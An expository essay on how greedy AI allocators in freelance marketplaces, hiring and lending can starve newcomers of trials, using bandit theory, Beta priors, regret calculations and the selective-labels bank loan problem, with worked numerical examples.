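# Exploration versus exploitation when AI systems allocate opportunities among newcomers

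## Allocating opportunities as a learning problem

Exploitation means choosing the candidate that looks best on present knowledge, and exploration means choosing a candidate partly to learn from the outcome. A freelance marketplace faces a trade-off between the two each time its software recommends a translator for a job. Suppose one translator has done 100 jobs there and satisfied 60 of the clients, and another has just signed up. The experienced translator is the better bet for today's client. But if the marketplace chooses this way every day, it may never learn that the new translator would have satisfied 80 clients in 100.

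AI systems now make or influence many choices like this one. Recommender systems pick which videos reach an audience, credit scores help decide who gets a loan, résumé screeners pick who gets an interview, and people ask language models which product or applicant to choose. An *allocator* is any such system, or a person using one, that decides which candidates get a scarce opportunity. A *newcomer* is a candidate with little or no record that the allocator can learn from. Candidates need not be people, so a song nobody has played and a firm that has never borrowed are also newcomers. An *incumbent* is a candidate with a long record, or one the allocator already knows well. A *greedy* allocator always exploits, even if it revises its estimates after every outcome.

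The mathematical model of this situation is the *bandit problem*, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and sees only the outcome of the option chosen. The name comes from slot machines, once called one-armed bandits. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler in front of several machines that look identical but pay out differently. Medical trials were an early motivation for the mathematics, since a doctor who gives a patient one treatment does not learn what another would have done. By contrast, an investor who buys one stock in the morning can look up how every other stock did by the evening, and so never has to buy a stock just to learn about it. Lenders, employers and recommender systems are mostly like the doctor, in that they see only the results of the choices they make.

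Researchers score an allocator by comparing it with one that knew the best option from the start. Write μ(a) for the true success rate of option a, and μ* for the highest such rate. Over T rounds the allocator's *regret* is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where a₁ is the option it chose in round 1, and so on. Trying something that turns out worse adds to regret, and so does staying with an option when a better one was available. The allocator's own records contain the failed trials. They contain no trace of the good candidate it never tried.

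### The incumbent and the newcomer in numbers

The two translators can stand for any incumbent and any newcomer. Each has a true success rate between 0 and 1, which the allocator does not know. The allocator represents its belief about that rate as a probability distribution, called the *prior* before any outcomes come in and the *posterior* afterwards. The Beta distribution is convenient for yes-or-no outcomes. Beta(α, β) has mean α/(α+β), and *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the updating rule, which adds 1 to α for each success and 1 to β for each failure.

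The belief about the incumbent's success rate starts as Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. After sixty successes and forty failures, it becomes Beta(61, 41), with a mean of 0.598 and a standard deviation of 0.048. The newcomer has no outcomes yet, so the belief about it is still the prior, which the marketplace can base on the newcomers it tried in past years. In this example, their success rates follow Beta(2, 2), a single-peaked distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. About one newcomer in ten from this pool satisfies more than 80 percent of clients, and about one in ten satisfies fewer than 20 percent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) also draws the success rates of its simulated candidates from Beta(2, 2).

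Averaged over the incumbent's possible success rates, the probability that the newcomer is better is about 0.36, and when it is better, the difference is about 0.15 on average. Yet an allocator that sorts by expected success rate ranks the newcomer second every time, because its expected rate is 0.5 and the incumbent's is 0.598. New outcomes for the incumbent are unlikely to change this ranking, since it would take 21 failures in a row to pull the incumbent's mean below 0.5.

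The two standard deviations measure *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more trials. Outcomes also depend on chance, so even an allocator that knew a translator's rate was exactly 0.5 could not predict whether the next client would be happy, however much data it had.

The difference is clearer with a third candidate, a veteran translator with 100 jobs and 50 satisfied clients, whose estimate starts from the same uniform prior as the incumbent's.

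| Candidate | Record | Belief | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of being better than the incumbent | Mean after one more success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60 of 100 | Beta(61, 41) | 0.598 | 0.048 | – | 0.602 |
| Newcomer | none | Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.22 | about 0.36 | 0.600 |
| Veteran | 50 of 100 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.500 | 0.049 | about 0.08 | 0.505 |

A forecaster should give the veteran and the newcomer the same chance of success on their next job. But another trial would barely change the veteran's estimated success rate, while one success would raise the newcomer's just above it. Russo and colleagues describe a very similar case with three options, which have succeeded 600 times in 1,000, 400 times in 1,000, and twice in five. Trying the option with 400 successes again is pointless, since it has almost no chance of being the best. The option with five trials has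 about an 18 percent chance of being the best, so an agent with many rounds ahead should try it, but a greedy agent would keep picking the option with 600 successes more or less forever.

Judging by group averages is a separate problem. Beta(2, 2) describes a group and contains nothing specific to this translator. It is useful because of its spread. An allocator that reduces the distribution to the single number 0.5 discards that spread and will treat the newcomer exactly like the veteran. Data on thousands of past newcomers might establish the group's average to three decimal places and still leave great uncertainty about the individual.

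In some settings, typically hiring, each candidate appears only once, so the allocator can't build up a record of each person. It instead learns how features of an application relate to later success, and the "newcomer" is a type of applicant rather than an individual. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) illustrates this with theatre majors. A firm that has interviewed five of them has a rough estimate of how likely theatre majors are to succeed, and each further interview improves the estimate for those who apply next.

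The prior may also be wrong. If past newcomers got worse jobs, or if the allocator tried only an unrepresentative selection of them, then Beta(2, 2) misdescribes today's newcomer, and even careful reasoning from it will give bad answers. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) acknowledge that a distribution biased against a group leads to unfair decisions about that group. But they argue that people can at least inspect and dispute an explicit distribution, which is harder when the same assumption is part of an ad hoc scoring rule. That seems right, as long as someone does inspect the distribution.

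### What it means to starve newcomers

People who complain that a system starves newcomers may mean that newcomers get less than incumbents do. This is true in the example, where a greedy marketplace gives all of the next 100 jobs to the incumbent. The gap is easy to document, but we can learn little from it, because any sensible rule would give less to newcomers who were worse on average.

A stronger complaint, that newcomers get less than their expected quality warrants, does not apply in the example. Half of all jobs given to newcomers from this pool go well, so 0.5 is the correct forecast, and 0.5 is less than 0.598. The allocator gives the newcomer nothing but has not undervalued them. The complaint would be true if the software scored the new translator at 0.3 because of an empty profile page, or placed the translator below an incumbent whose own expected rate was 0.45. Singh and colleagues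 prove that sorting candidates by expected merit maximizes the chooser's own expected utility in a single ranking.

They still call the result unfair. Their axiom is that if A is at least as good as B with probability ρ, a fair policy treats A at least as well as B with probability at least ρ. Under this axiom, the newcomer would come first about 36 times in 100. The axiom is a claim about what candidates are owed when nobody can be sure who is better, and it can require something that an interest in learning would not, as one of their examples shows. A job portal recommends one person. It can identify a majority candidate of merit 1. An under-represented group of n candidates contains one of merit 1 + ε, the rest have merit 0, and the portal cannot tell which is which. Their axiom requires the portal to recommend each of the n with probability 1/n, which gives an average merit of only (1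 + ε)/n.

Suppose that n = 100 and ε = 0.01, that a single recommendation reveals a candidate's merit, and that the portal can recommend the same person again. Searching the group would waste about 50 recommendations and gain 0.01 in each later round, so the portal would need nearly 5,000 rounds to recover the loss. A portal with a few hundred rounds ahead has no reason of its own to search, however unfair the outcome is by that axiom.

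The remaining complaint, which matters most for allocators that decide repeatedly, is that newcomers get fewer trials than they would from an allocator that considered later rounds. In the 100-job example, suppose for simplicity that the incumbent's success rate is fixed at 0.598. Staying with the incumbent yields 59.8 successes on average. Suppose the allocator instead gives the newcomer the first ten jobs, then gives the other 90 to whichever translator has the higher expected rate. The trial loses about one success on average, because the newcomer is expected to succeed on five of the ten jobs and the incumbent on six. With a probability of about 0.31, the newcomer succeeds on at least seven, which raises its expected rate to at least 0.64, and it gets the remaining 90 jobs. Otherwise the incumbent gets them. This approach averages 62.3 successes in total. An allocator that knew both rates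 in advance would average 65.0, so the crude ten-job trial cuts expected regret from 5.2 successes to 2.7.

The gain from exploring comes from being able to return to a known option. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates this with a small example. Someone holds an open box containing 10 and may pay 1 to open another, which contains 14 or nothing with equal chance. On its own, the closed box is worth 7 − 1 = 6 on average, which is less than 10. But the person can still take the 10 if the closed box is empty. Opening it therefore leads to 14 half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 12 − 1 = 11 after the payment, which is better than stopping.

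Here, *starvation* means giving a newcomer fewer trials than an allocator that accounted for later rounds would give. The greedy marketplace starves the newcomer even though it estimates the newcomer's quality accurately. Showing that a system's scores are accurate, or that they contain no bias against newcomers, therefore does not settle whether it starves them. A low count of opportunities does not settle this either, because if the marketplace were closing after the next job, giving that job to the incumbent would starve nobody.

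Hedden and Raghavan point out that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn all explore by deliberately showing some results of lower estimated quality, though they think platforms seldom use the best methods. They also note that hiring forces every firm to explore somewhat, because two firms cannot hire the same person, so even firms that agree on the ranking have to go further down the list. The translator example has one slot and an incumbent who never runs out of time, which makes it harsher on newcomers than a real labour market would be.

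### Why prediction has no term for learning

Many allocators rest on *supervised learning*, in which a model trains on past cases with known outcomes and then predicts the outcomes of new ones. As far as Li and colleagues could establish, most commercial hiring algorithms work this way. They write the resulting rule for interviews as

interview if Ê[Y | X; D] > c,

where Y is whether the firm would hire the applicant after an interview, X is the information on the application, D is the data so far and c is the cost of an interview. The left side is a forecast. Training pushes it to be accurate on the cases in D, and D is simply given. Nothing in the rule depends on which cases will join D as a result of today's choice.

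*Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices*, to shorten its title, contains the fuller sum. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) compares an uncertain option, with belief Beta(s, n − s), against an alternative whose success rate λ is known:

V(s, n) = max{ s/n − λ + γ·[ (s/n)·V(s+1, n+1) + (1 − s/n)·V(s, n+1) ], 0 }.

V is the value the uncertain option adds over using only the alternative, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rounds. The term s/n − λ is the immediate gain or loss from choosing the uncertain option now. For the newcomer, s is 2 and n is 4, so with λ = 0.598 this term is −0.098. The square bracket is the value of choosing again after seeing the outcome, whether a success (s and n both go up by 1) or a failure (only n does). The 0 stands for going back to the alternative. A supervised model supplies s/n, and an allocator that ranks on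 s/n alone in effect sets the square bracket to zero.

The bracketed term can be large even when few jobs remain. If we replace the discounting with a fixed number of remaining jobs, the recursion is short enough to work by hand. With two jobs left, starting with the newcomer yields 1.099 expected successes, compared with 1.196 for staying with the incumbent. With six left, trying the newcomer is still worse, but by less than 0.005 of a success, and with seven or more it is better. The threshold is this low because the allocator can drop the newcomer after one failure, at a loss of about a tenth of a success, or keep it for as long as it does well.

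Retraining a model on new outcomes does not by itself make it explore. Li and colleagues had their supervised model select from applicants in rounds of 100, add the outcomes it could observe to its data, and retrain before the next round. The model learned from the applicants it selected, but it gave no applicant a higher score for being informative to interview. Russo and colleagues describe standard supervised algorithms as learning "passively" from historical data. Exploration methods change the score, for instance by adding a bonus for uncertainty or by drawing the score at random from the posterior.

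The missing part is sometimes close to zero. Li and colleagues expect pure prediction to do as well as exploration, or better, where the initial data are rich and quality is not changing. They expect exploration to be worth more where data are sparse or the link between features and outcomes shifts over time. The veteran in the table has rich data. One more success moves the veteran's expected rate by 0.005, which would hardly ever change who gets the next job.

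## Greedy choice and the newcomer who is never tried again

A greedy allocator can try a newcomer and then never try them again. In the earlier example, the marketplace expected newcomers to satisfy half their clients, so the new translator never got a first job. Suppose instead that past newcomers did better and their success rates followed Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 0.667. The new translator now ranks above the incumbent, whose rate is still 0.598, and gets the next job. Further jobs then depend on how many of the first few clients are satisfied.

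| Newcomer's outcomes so far | Belief | Mean | Next job goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | newcomer |
| failure | Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | incumbent, from now on |
| success | Beta(3, 1) | 0.750 | newcomer |
| success, failure | Beta(3, 2) | 0.600 | newcomer |
| success, failure, failure | Beta(3, 3) | 0.500 | incumbent, from now on |
| success, failure, success | Beta(4, 2) | 0.667 | newcomer |

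A translator who would satisfy 80 clients in 100 fails the first job with probability 0.2. The marketplace then estimates the newcomer's success rate at 0.5 and the incumbent's at 0.598, so it goes back to the incumbent and never sees another outcome that could raise the newcomer's estimate. Two failures straight after an early success have the same effect. Across all such sequences, the marketplace permanently drops this excellent translator with probability about 0.32.

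After one failure, the marketplace's belief about this newcomer is Beta(2, 2), the same belief it started with about newcomers in the earlier example. There, another trial was worthwhile whenever seven or more jobs remained. So the greedy marketplace shuts this newcomer out too, one job later.

Each job that goes to the incumbent instead of this translator loses about 0.2 of a success. The chance of dropping the translator is 0.32, so the average loss is about 0.065 successes per job, or 65 over 1,000 jobs and 650 over 10,000.

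Another newcomer from the same pool might satisfy only 30 clients in 100. The marketplace's first estimate, 0.667, is much further off for this translator than it was for the excellent one. But the marketplace gives the weak translator only about two jobs on average before going back to the incumbent, so it loses only about 0.6 of a success in total, however many jobs follow.

The difference arises because a greedy allocator gets new evidence only about the candidate it currently ranks first. If it overrates that candidate, outcomes lower the estimate until the candidate loses first place. Outcomes also correct the estimate of an underrated candidate who still ranks first, as happens with the excellent translator about two times in three. But if a low estimate keeps a candidate out of first place, no outcomes arrive and the error stays. An audit of the marketplace's scores for the translators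 it uses would therefore find them accurate, because the lasting mistakes concern people it no longer uses.

### Why the loss can be permanent

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who must choose among a few prices without knowing how customers will respond. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy, with later profits discounted, may never find out which price is best. This is usually called *incomplete learning*, meaning that with some positive probability the decision-maker picks the best option only a finite number of times, even if the rounds never end. Because a seller who explores as much as is worthwhile can still give up on the right price, losing a good candidate does not prove starvation, which requires that the allocator gave up too early.

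Greedy allocators give up on options too early. In the textbook illustration, an allocator tries each of two options once, then always picks the one with the higher average. If the better option fails and the worse one succeeds, the better option's average is 0, while the worse option's average always stays above 0 because it includes a success. The allocator therefore never tries the better option again. If the true success rates are 0.8 and 0.6, this happens with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

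A longer trial period may not solve this. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who each read all past reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review. Customers who pick the product with the better average act together as a greedy algorithm. Suppose that each product starts with N₀ reviews, that neither product's true rate of good reviews is close to 0 or 1, and that the two rates differ by less than about 1/√N₀. Then the probability that nobody ever picks the better product is at least some constant times 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the trial period only halves this minimum. The proof multiplies the probabilities of two independent events: the better product's first N₀ reviews have a low average, and the worse product's running average then stays above that level forever.

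If the true rates differ by a larger amount Δ, the bound shrinks exponentially in N₀Δ². A trial period therefore protects an outstanding newcomer much better than one who is only slightly better than the incumbent.

This failure makes regret proportional to time. If the greedy customers miss the better product with probability p, their expected regret over T rounds is at least Δ·p·T, because each round adds Δ when they miss it. The regret of the best exploring algorithms grows like log T. At these long-run rates, going from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds adds about a third to their regret and multiplies the greedy allocator's by about ten.

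Banihashem and colleagues also prove a result for greedy allocators with accurate priors, meaning that the true rates are drawn from the distributions the allocator believes in. If option A has an expected rate of 0.7 and option B has one of 0.5, the probability that the allocator never tries B is at least 0.2, the difference between the expected rates.

The difference between the two expected rates starts at 0.2 and changes as outcomes come in. Because the beliefs are accurate, its average over all possible futures stays at 0.2. The allocator first tries B when the difference has fallen to zero or below, so the futures in which B gets a trial contribute nothing positive to the average. The futures in which B is never tried must therefore contribute at least 0.2. Since the difference can never exceed 1, those futures must have a total probability of at least 0.2. The theorem applies regardless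 of which option is new. In the Beta(2, 1) example, the incumbent is the one with at least a 7 percent chance of never getting another job.

Sometimes an allocator can learn about one option from the outcomes of another. If it knew that two translators' success rates summed to 1.4, then after learning that one rate was 0.6 it could infer that the other was 0.8, and greedy choice would find the better translator. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when such links are enough for greedy choice to succeed, for problems with finitely many possible sets of success rates.

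Their condition is whether a *decoy* exists. A decoy is a false set of success rates for all the options in which the wrong option is best but its own rate is correct. An allocator that believes a decoy keeps choosing the wrong option, and the outcomes are consistent with its belief. If a decoy exists, greedy choice gets stuck on it with positive probability, at least when it starts from one outcome per option. If none exists, its regret grows only like log T. In the translator example, "the incumbent succeeds 59.8 percent of the time and the newcomer 50 percent" is a decoy whenever the newcomer's true rate is 80 percent. The probability of getting stuck can be very small, and the theorem does not establish how often it is large.

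The discussion so far assumes that a different person makes each choice. But clients often have several jobs to give out and might explore for their own benefit. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) gave each user a fixed number of consecutive choices, a small penalty for each try and access to the full history. They found that learning still fails with positive probability, however many choices each user gets and whether users care about the total, the best or the worst of their outcomes.

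The translator example shows why. Suppose the newcomer again starts at Beta(2, 2) and each client has ten jobs to give out. The first client finds a trial worthwhile. If it fails, the newcomer's expected rate drops to 0.4, and it would take three successes in a row to overtake the incumbent. With only ten jobs, another trial isn't worthwhile for this client or any later one. A hundred such clients have a thousand jobs between them, which is plenty to find out how good the newcomer is, but no single client has a reason to try.

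### Varied candidates and varied users

The failure theorems mostly assume that an option looks equally good for everyone, which is not true in many applications. A treatment that seems worse on average may still seem best for some patients, and if those patients turn up often enough, a greedy doctor will keep trying it.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, made this precise. Each person arrives with a list of numerical features X, and each option i has unknown weights βᵢ, so that its expected result for that person is the weighted sum Xᵀβᵢ. The greedy rule estimates the weights by regression and picks the option with the higher predicted result. Their condition, *covariate diversity*, is that for some constant λ₀ > 0 and every direction u,

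λ_min( E[ XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀,

where 1{·} keeps only the people on one side of the dividing line that u defines, and λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue, measures how much their features vary in the direction where they vary least. In words, however one splits the population with a straight cut through the origin, the people on each side must still differ from one another in every respect.

With two options, the greedy rule uses its current estimates to split people into two groups and gives each group a different option. Covariate diversity guarantees that a constant fraction of people falls in each group, whatever the estimates are, so both options keep getting tried. It also guarantees that the people who try each option vary enough for the regression to find the true weights. New data therefore corrects bad early estimates. Under a further standard condition, which limits how often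 the two options are nearly tied, regret grows like log T, the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

Related results need even less variety. Bastani and colleagues report that Kannan and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the features and then added a little random noise, and greedy choice still did well. For such settings, which Raghavan and colleagues (2023) also studied, Slivkins and colleagues describe a bound of roughly √T/σ, where σ is the size of the noise, so the guarantee weakens as the noise shrinks. In tests by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, greedy choice also had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Those datasets came from areas such as medicine, language and sensors, and good results on them do not show how greedy choice treats an option that arrives with no record.

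The condition is also easy to break. If the model includes a baseline, a constant term that raises or lowers an option's predicted result for everybody, then a cut exists with the whole population on one side, and covariate diversity fails. A new translator's general competence is such a baseline. If the marketplace underestimates it badly enough, the translator ranks second for every client, however much the clients differ. The guarantee also disappears with more than two options, since one option can rank below some other for everyone. Greedy choice can still succeed in these cases, and is more likely to when outcomes are less noisy, options are fewer and initial data are richer.

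A yes-or-no feature causes the same trouble in lending. Suppose a feature equals 1 for applicants with no credit file and 0 for the rest. If the lender's model puts a large enough penalty on it, the lender approves only applicants with the value 0, so the approved loans contain no information about whether the others would have repaid. Differences in income and debt help only if they lift some applicants without a file above the cutoff, so repayment data can correct a moderate penalty but not a severe one.

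Slivkins and colleagues prove a version of this for the choice among options. If each option's features vary in every direction, independently of the others, no decoy exists. But if one option depends entirely on a feature that none of the others has, a decoy can exist, because the allocator can be completely wrong about that feature without any outcome contradicting it. A résumé screener can learn about the value of a degree from every graduate the firm hires, but it learns nothing about theatre training until the firm hires someone who has it.

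Feeds come closest to meeting the condition because users' tastes vary widely. A new cooking video that the system rates as mediocre may still be the best match for a few people who watch mostly cooking videos. A greedy system will show it to those viewers, and their reactions will go into its record. This works only if the system can tell from the video's content who those viewers are and has not marked the video down for everyone because its creator is unknown.

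Bastani and colleagues suggest checking for this with their Greedy-First algorithm, which begins greedily and keeps measuring how varied the data on each option are. If some option's data become too sparse or too uniform, it switches to an algorithm that explores deliberately.

### Very many options

Variety among users lets a greedy rule explore without deliberate experimentation, and so does a large number of options. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) studied problems with at least √T options, where T is the number of rounds, and gave online labour markets and media platforms as examples. In their simulations, a greedy rule beat standard exploration methods, which spent too many rounds on merely decent options.

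Greedy choice loses individual good options here just as often as before, but it is unlikely to lose all of them. Suppose ten new translators, each with a true rate of 0.8, join the marketplace under the Beta(2, 1) prior. Each has a 0.32 chance of a run of bad luck that would push it below the incumbent for good. The chance that this happens to all ten is about one in 80,000, so the marketplace almost certainly ends up with an excellent translator.

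For yes-or-no outcomes, Bayati and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's regret is at most about the larger of k and T/k, ignoring logarithmic factors. At k = √T this matches the lowest regret that any method can achieve. With more than √T options, the allocator should consider only a random subset. The main results require a pool with plenty of near-perfect options, in which the share with a success rate above 1 − ε is roughly proportional to ε. A Beta(2, 1) pool meets this requirement, with 19 percent of candidates above 0.9, but a Beta(2, 2) pool has fewer than 3 percent above 0.9 and does not. The results change somewhat for pools of the second kind.

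Jedor and Louëdec (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion and add that greedy choice does even better by comparison over short periods. They recommend it as the best compromise for many practical problems with a large number of options.

This is strong evidence that a platform with plenty of good content can do well without exploring much. But the greedy rule in these papers tries every option once (or every option in the random subset) before it starts to exploit. In practice, a newcomer may not get that first trial, and a marketplace with the Beta(2, 2) prior would never provide it.

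The other limit is whose interests the result protects. With 10,000 rounds and 50,000 videos, a near-optimal policy shows about 100 random videos and never shows the other 49,900. Those videos are not starved, but their creators may still have a complaint about fairness.

Abundance helps employers in much the same way, as long as they can use any of several good people. It helps lenders less, because a lender that approves everyone above a cutoff wants every good borrower, so finding many does not make up for wrongly refusing others.

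### A steady stream of arrivals

New candidates keep arriving in all three settings, but a greedy allocator stops trying them once it has an established candidate who is better than the average newcomer. Suppose the marketplace has settled on a translator with a well-established rate of 0.70. A new arrival under the Beta(2, 1) prior has an expected rate of 0.667, so a greedy marketplace passes over that newcomer and every later one, even though 51 percent of the newcomers in this pool are better than the translator it has.

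Greedy choice can still reach newcomers when incumbents leave or run out of capacity, as when news videos go out of date or firms hire the people at the top of the list. Hedden and Raghavan simulated the hiring case with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, letting greedy firms choose in turn among whoever was left. This forced firms to try other candidates but did not remove the problem, since firms that shared the same information still had more regret than firms that had formed separate opinions. A video platform has no such capacity limit, because it can show one popular video to any number of people.

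### People who ignore the ranking

Some people try newcomers regardless of the estimates, because they like novelty, know the person, or overrate what they have not tried. If the results go into a shared record, these people explore on behalf of everyone else who uses it.

In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem and colleagues model optimists as people who judge an option by its average plus √(η/n), where n is the number of past outcomes and η sets the degree of optimism. If a randomly chosen fraction q of customers are optimists, the loss from learning is about 1/q times what it would be if everyone were an optimist. With 5 percent optimists, the loss is about 20 times as large, but it is a one-off and can be small compared with the loss from years of choosing the wrong product. Their bound also includes a term that grows with time, T, though it shrinks exponentially as η increases. This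 term becomes negligible only if the optimists are extreme, with η growing like log T. Pessimists do not help, since a population of them misses the better option about as often as people who go by the plain average.

The condition is plausible for feeds, where users also search, browse and follow links from friends, and the platform records what they watch. In hiring, it holds if some managers overrule the screener and the firm feeds the outcomes of those hires back into the model. In lending, it depends on staff who can approve a loan against the score, and an automated lender may have none. Without such overrides, a screener or lender loses this source of exploration.

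### When to expect starvation

The theory predicts starvation when a newcomer's expected quality is below the incumbent's, either from the start or after one or two bad outcomes, and enough rounds remain for a trial to be worthwhile. The prediction also requires that other candidates' results reveal little about the newcomer, that the allocator has no surplus of equally good candidates it has already tried, and that nobody else's choices are adding to the newcomer's record. A lender with a strict cutoff and a heavy penalty for having no credit file fits these conditions well, as does a firm whose screener has never seen a hire from a certain background.

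The prediction fails if any one of these conditions fails. If the allocator has already learned to value a newcomer's strengths, the newcomer will rank first for somebody and get a trial without any special effort. A video platform with thousands of good videos can be greedy with little loss to its viewers, as long as it shows a reasonable number of new ones at least once. When few rounds remain, or when almost all past newcomers have been worse than the incumbent, a forward-looking allocator would pass over the newcomer too.

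## Outcomes seen only for those selected: lending

A lender finds out whether people repay only by lending to them. Its records therefore have *selective labels*, meaning that they contain outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) only for the applicants it chose. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from LendingClub, an American online lender. The company's public files for 2012 contain 53,367 loans with a final outcome, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 rejected applications with no outcome.

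Selective labels are a different problem from a small sample. A small random sample gives rough estimates for everybody, and these improve as more data arrive. But a lender can collect outcomes for decades without learning whether the kind of applicant it always rejects would have repaid. Like the marketplace's records, its accounts show which approvals were mistakes but not which rejections were.

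### A lender that retrains on its own loans

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $100. It earns $20 when the borrower repays and loses $80 when the borrower defaults, so it breaks even if 80 percent of borrowers repay. Its scorecard, a model that predicts repayment from the application, sorts applicants into three groups. The predicted repayment rate for each group is the share of past borrowers in that group who repaid. The lender approves every group whose predicted rate is at least 80 percent, and it retrains the scorecard each year on the loans it has made.

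| Applicants per year | True repayment rate | Early loans repaid | Record after one more year | Decision from then on | Cost of the error over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with a credit file | 90% | 900 of 1,000 | 1,620 of 1,800 | approve | none |
| 100 salaried, no credit file | 90% | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | reject | $10,000 |
| 100 self-employed, no credit file | 70% | 9 of 10 | 79 of 110 | reject | $1,000 |

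By chance, the first ten loans to each group without a credit file gave the scorecard a misleading repayment rate. The self-employed applicants scored too high, so the lender approved 100 of them, lost $1,000 and corrected the error within a year. The salaried applicants are as reliable as the people with files, but they scored too low. A group that repays 90 percent of the time has a 7 percent chance of repaying seven or fewer of its first ten loans. The lender never approves another salaried applicant without a file, so their record stays at 7 of 10 and the lender gives up $1,000 a year in profit.

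After ten years, the lender has 9,000 outcomes for people with credit files and still only ten for salaried people without credit files. Its scorecard is accurate for everyone the lender approves.

### The bank loan problem

The *bank loan problem* is a bandit problem with two options, approve and reject, in which rejecting always gives a reward of zero and no information. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) define it in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* for a lender that gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 1 when a borrower defaults. They call wrong rejections self-fulfilling and wrong approvals self-correcting.

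Their remedy, an algorithm called PLOT, is designed for neural networks. It first trains a model on the real outcomes so far. It then picks at random some of the applicants this model would reject and adds them to the data as if they had repaid. Next, it trains a copy of the model on this enlarged dataset and approves the applicants the copy approves. Afterwards it discards the invented repayments and records the real outcomes of the loans it made.

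The method works because an invented repayment changes a group's repayment rate more when the lender has less data on that group. Suppose the example lender receives six applications from salaried people without files and counts all six as repaid. The salaried group's record would rise from 7 of 10 to 13 of 16, or 81 percent, so the lender approves them. The same six invented repayments would move the self-employed group only from 79 of 110 to 85 of 116, or 73 percent, so the lender still rejects them. If the six salaried borrowers then repay, their group's real record is 13 of 16, and the lender no longer needs invented repayments to approve similar applicants.

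Pacchiano and colleagues compared PLOT with a greedy method, with one that approves at random less and less often, and with NeuralUCB, which adds an exploration bonus to a neural network's predictions. PLOT's regret was competitive on all three datasets and lowest on one. PLOT was also three to five times as likely to overturn the rejection of a good case as of a bad one. However, none of the datasets contained loans. The tasks were predicting who earns more than $50,000, predicting who responds to a bank's marketing, and recognizing handwritten fives. The algorithm also receives each outcome immediately, whereas a lender may wait months or years. And the proof that its regret grows only logarithmically assumes that no applicant's chance of repaying is close to the cutoff, which excludes the marginal applicants a lender would most want to learn about.

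Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, worked out the best possible policy for a simpler case, in which nothing distinguishes one applicant from another. The lender should approve while its estimated repayment rate is above a threshold, and the threshold should rise as outcomes come in. The reasoning is in an earlier version, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020). If c is the break-even rate and the lender has seen n outcomes, it stops lending once its estimate falls to c_n or below, where

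c_n ≤ c_{n+1} ≤ … ≤ c.

The thresholds come from the recursion in the earlier Gittins calculation, with c in place of the known alternative's success rate. With a lot of data, the threshold reaches c and the lender behaves greedily.

Treated as a Beta(7, 3) belief, the example lender's record of 7 repayments out of 10 gives about a 26 percent chance that the salaried group's true rate is above 80 percent. Suppose the lender makes ten trial loans to this group and continues only if at least nine borrowers repay. It expects to lose $10 per trial loan, or $100 in total. All ten borrowers repay with probability 0.087, which would raise the lender's estimate to 85 percent and make each later loan worth $5. The trial pays for itself if about 240 more applicants from this group are still to come, less than two and a half years' worth. Since the group's true rate is 90 percent, at least nine borrowers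 would repay, and the lender would continue, about three times out of four.

When applicants fall into a limited number of types, Wei shows that the best policy uses a separate threshold for each type. Because Wei's lender discounts future profits, it can still stop lending to a good type after bad luck. A lender that cared only about its long-run average profit should always keep approving applicants with some positive probability, because the loss from doing so would be negligible.

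Ordinary lending practice is closer to the greedy rule. Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting*, point out that a lender who approves the applicants with the best scores and feeds the results back into the scorecard is running a greedy bandit algorithm. In their simulation, 100 applicants from four groups arrive each round, and the lender approves ten and learns nothing about one group from the results of another. Two lenders that explored did better than the greedy one when their statistical model matched how defaults arose, but the results were less clear when it did not. Greedy lending also performed strongly with only one group, which agrees with the earlier result that variation among applicants can provide some of the exploration.

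### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Many lenders and researchers instead use *reject inference*, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, usually so that the lender can add them to the training data. Mirpourian (2024) explains in *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference* that the method is appealing because it can run alongside a lender's existing process and requires no risky loans. Women's World Banking, the non-profit that published the report, has worked with more than ten lenders and found that they strongly resist changing how they assess credit.

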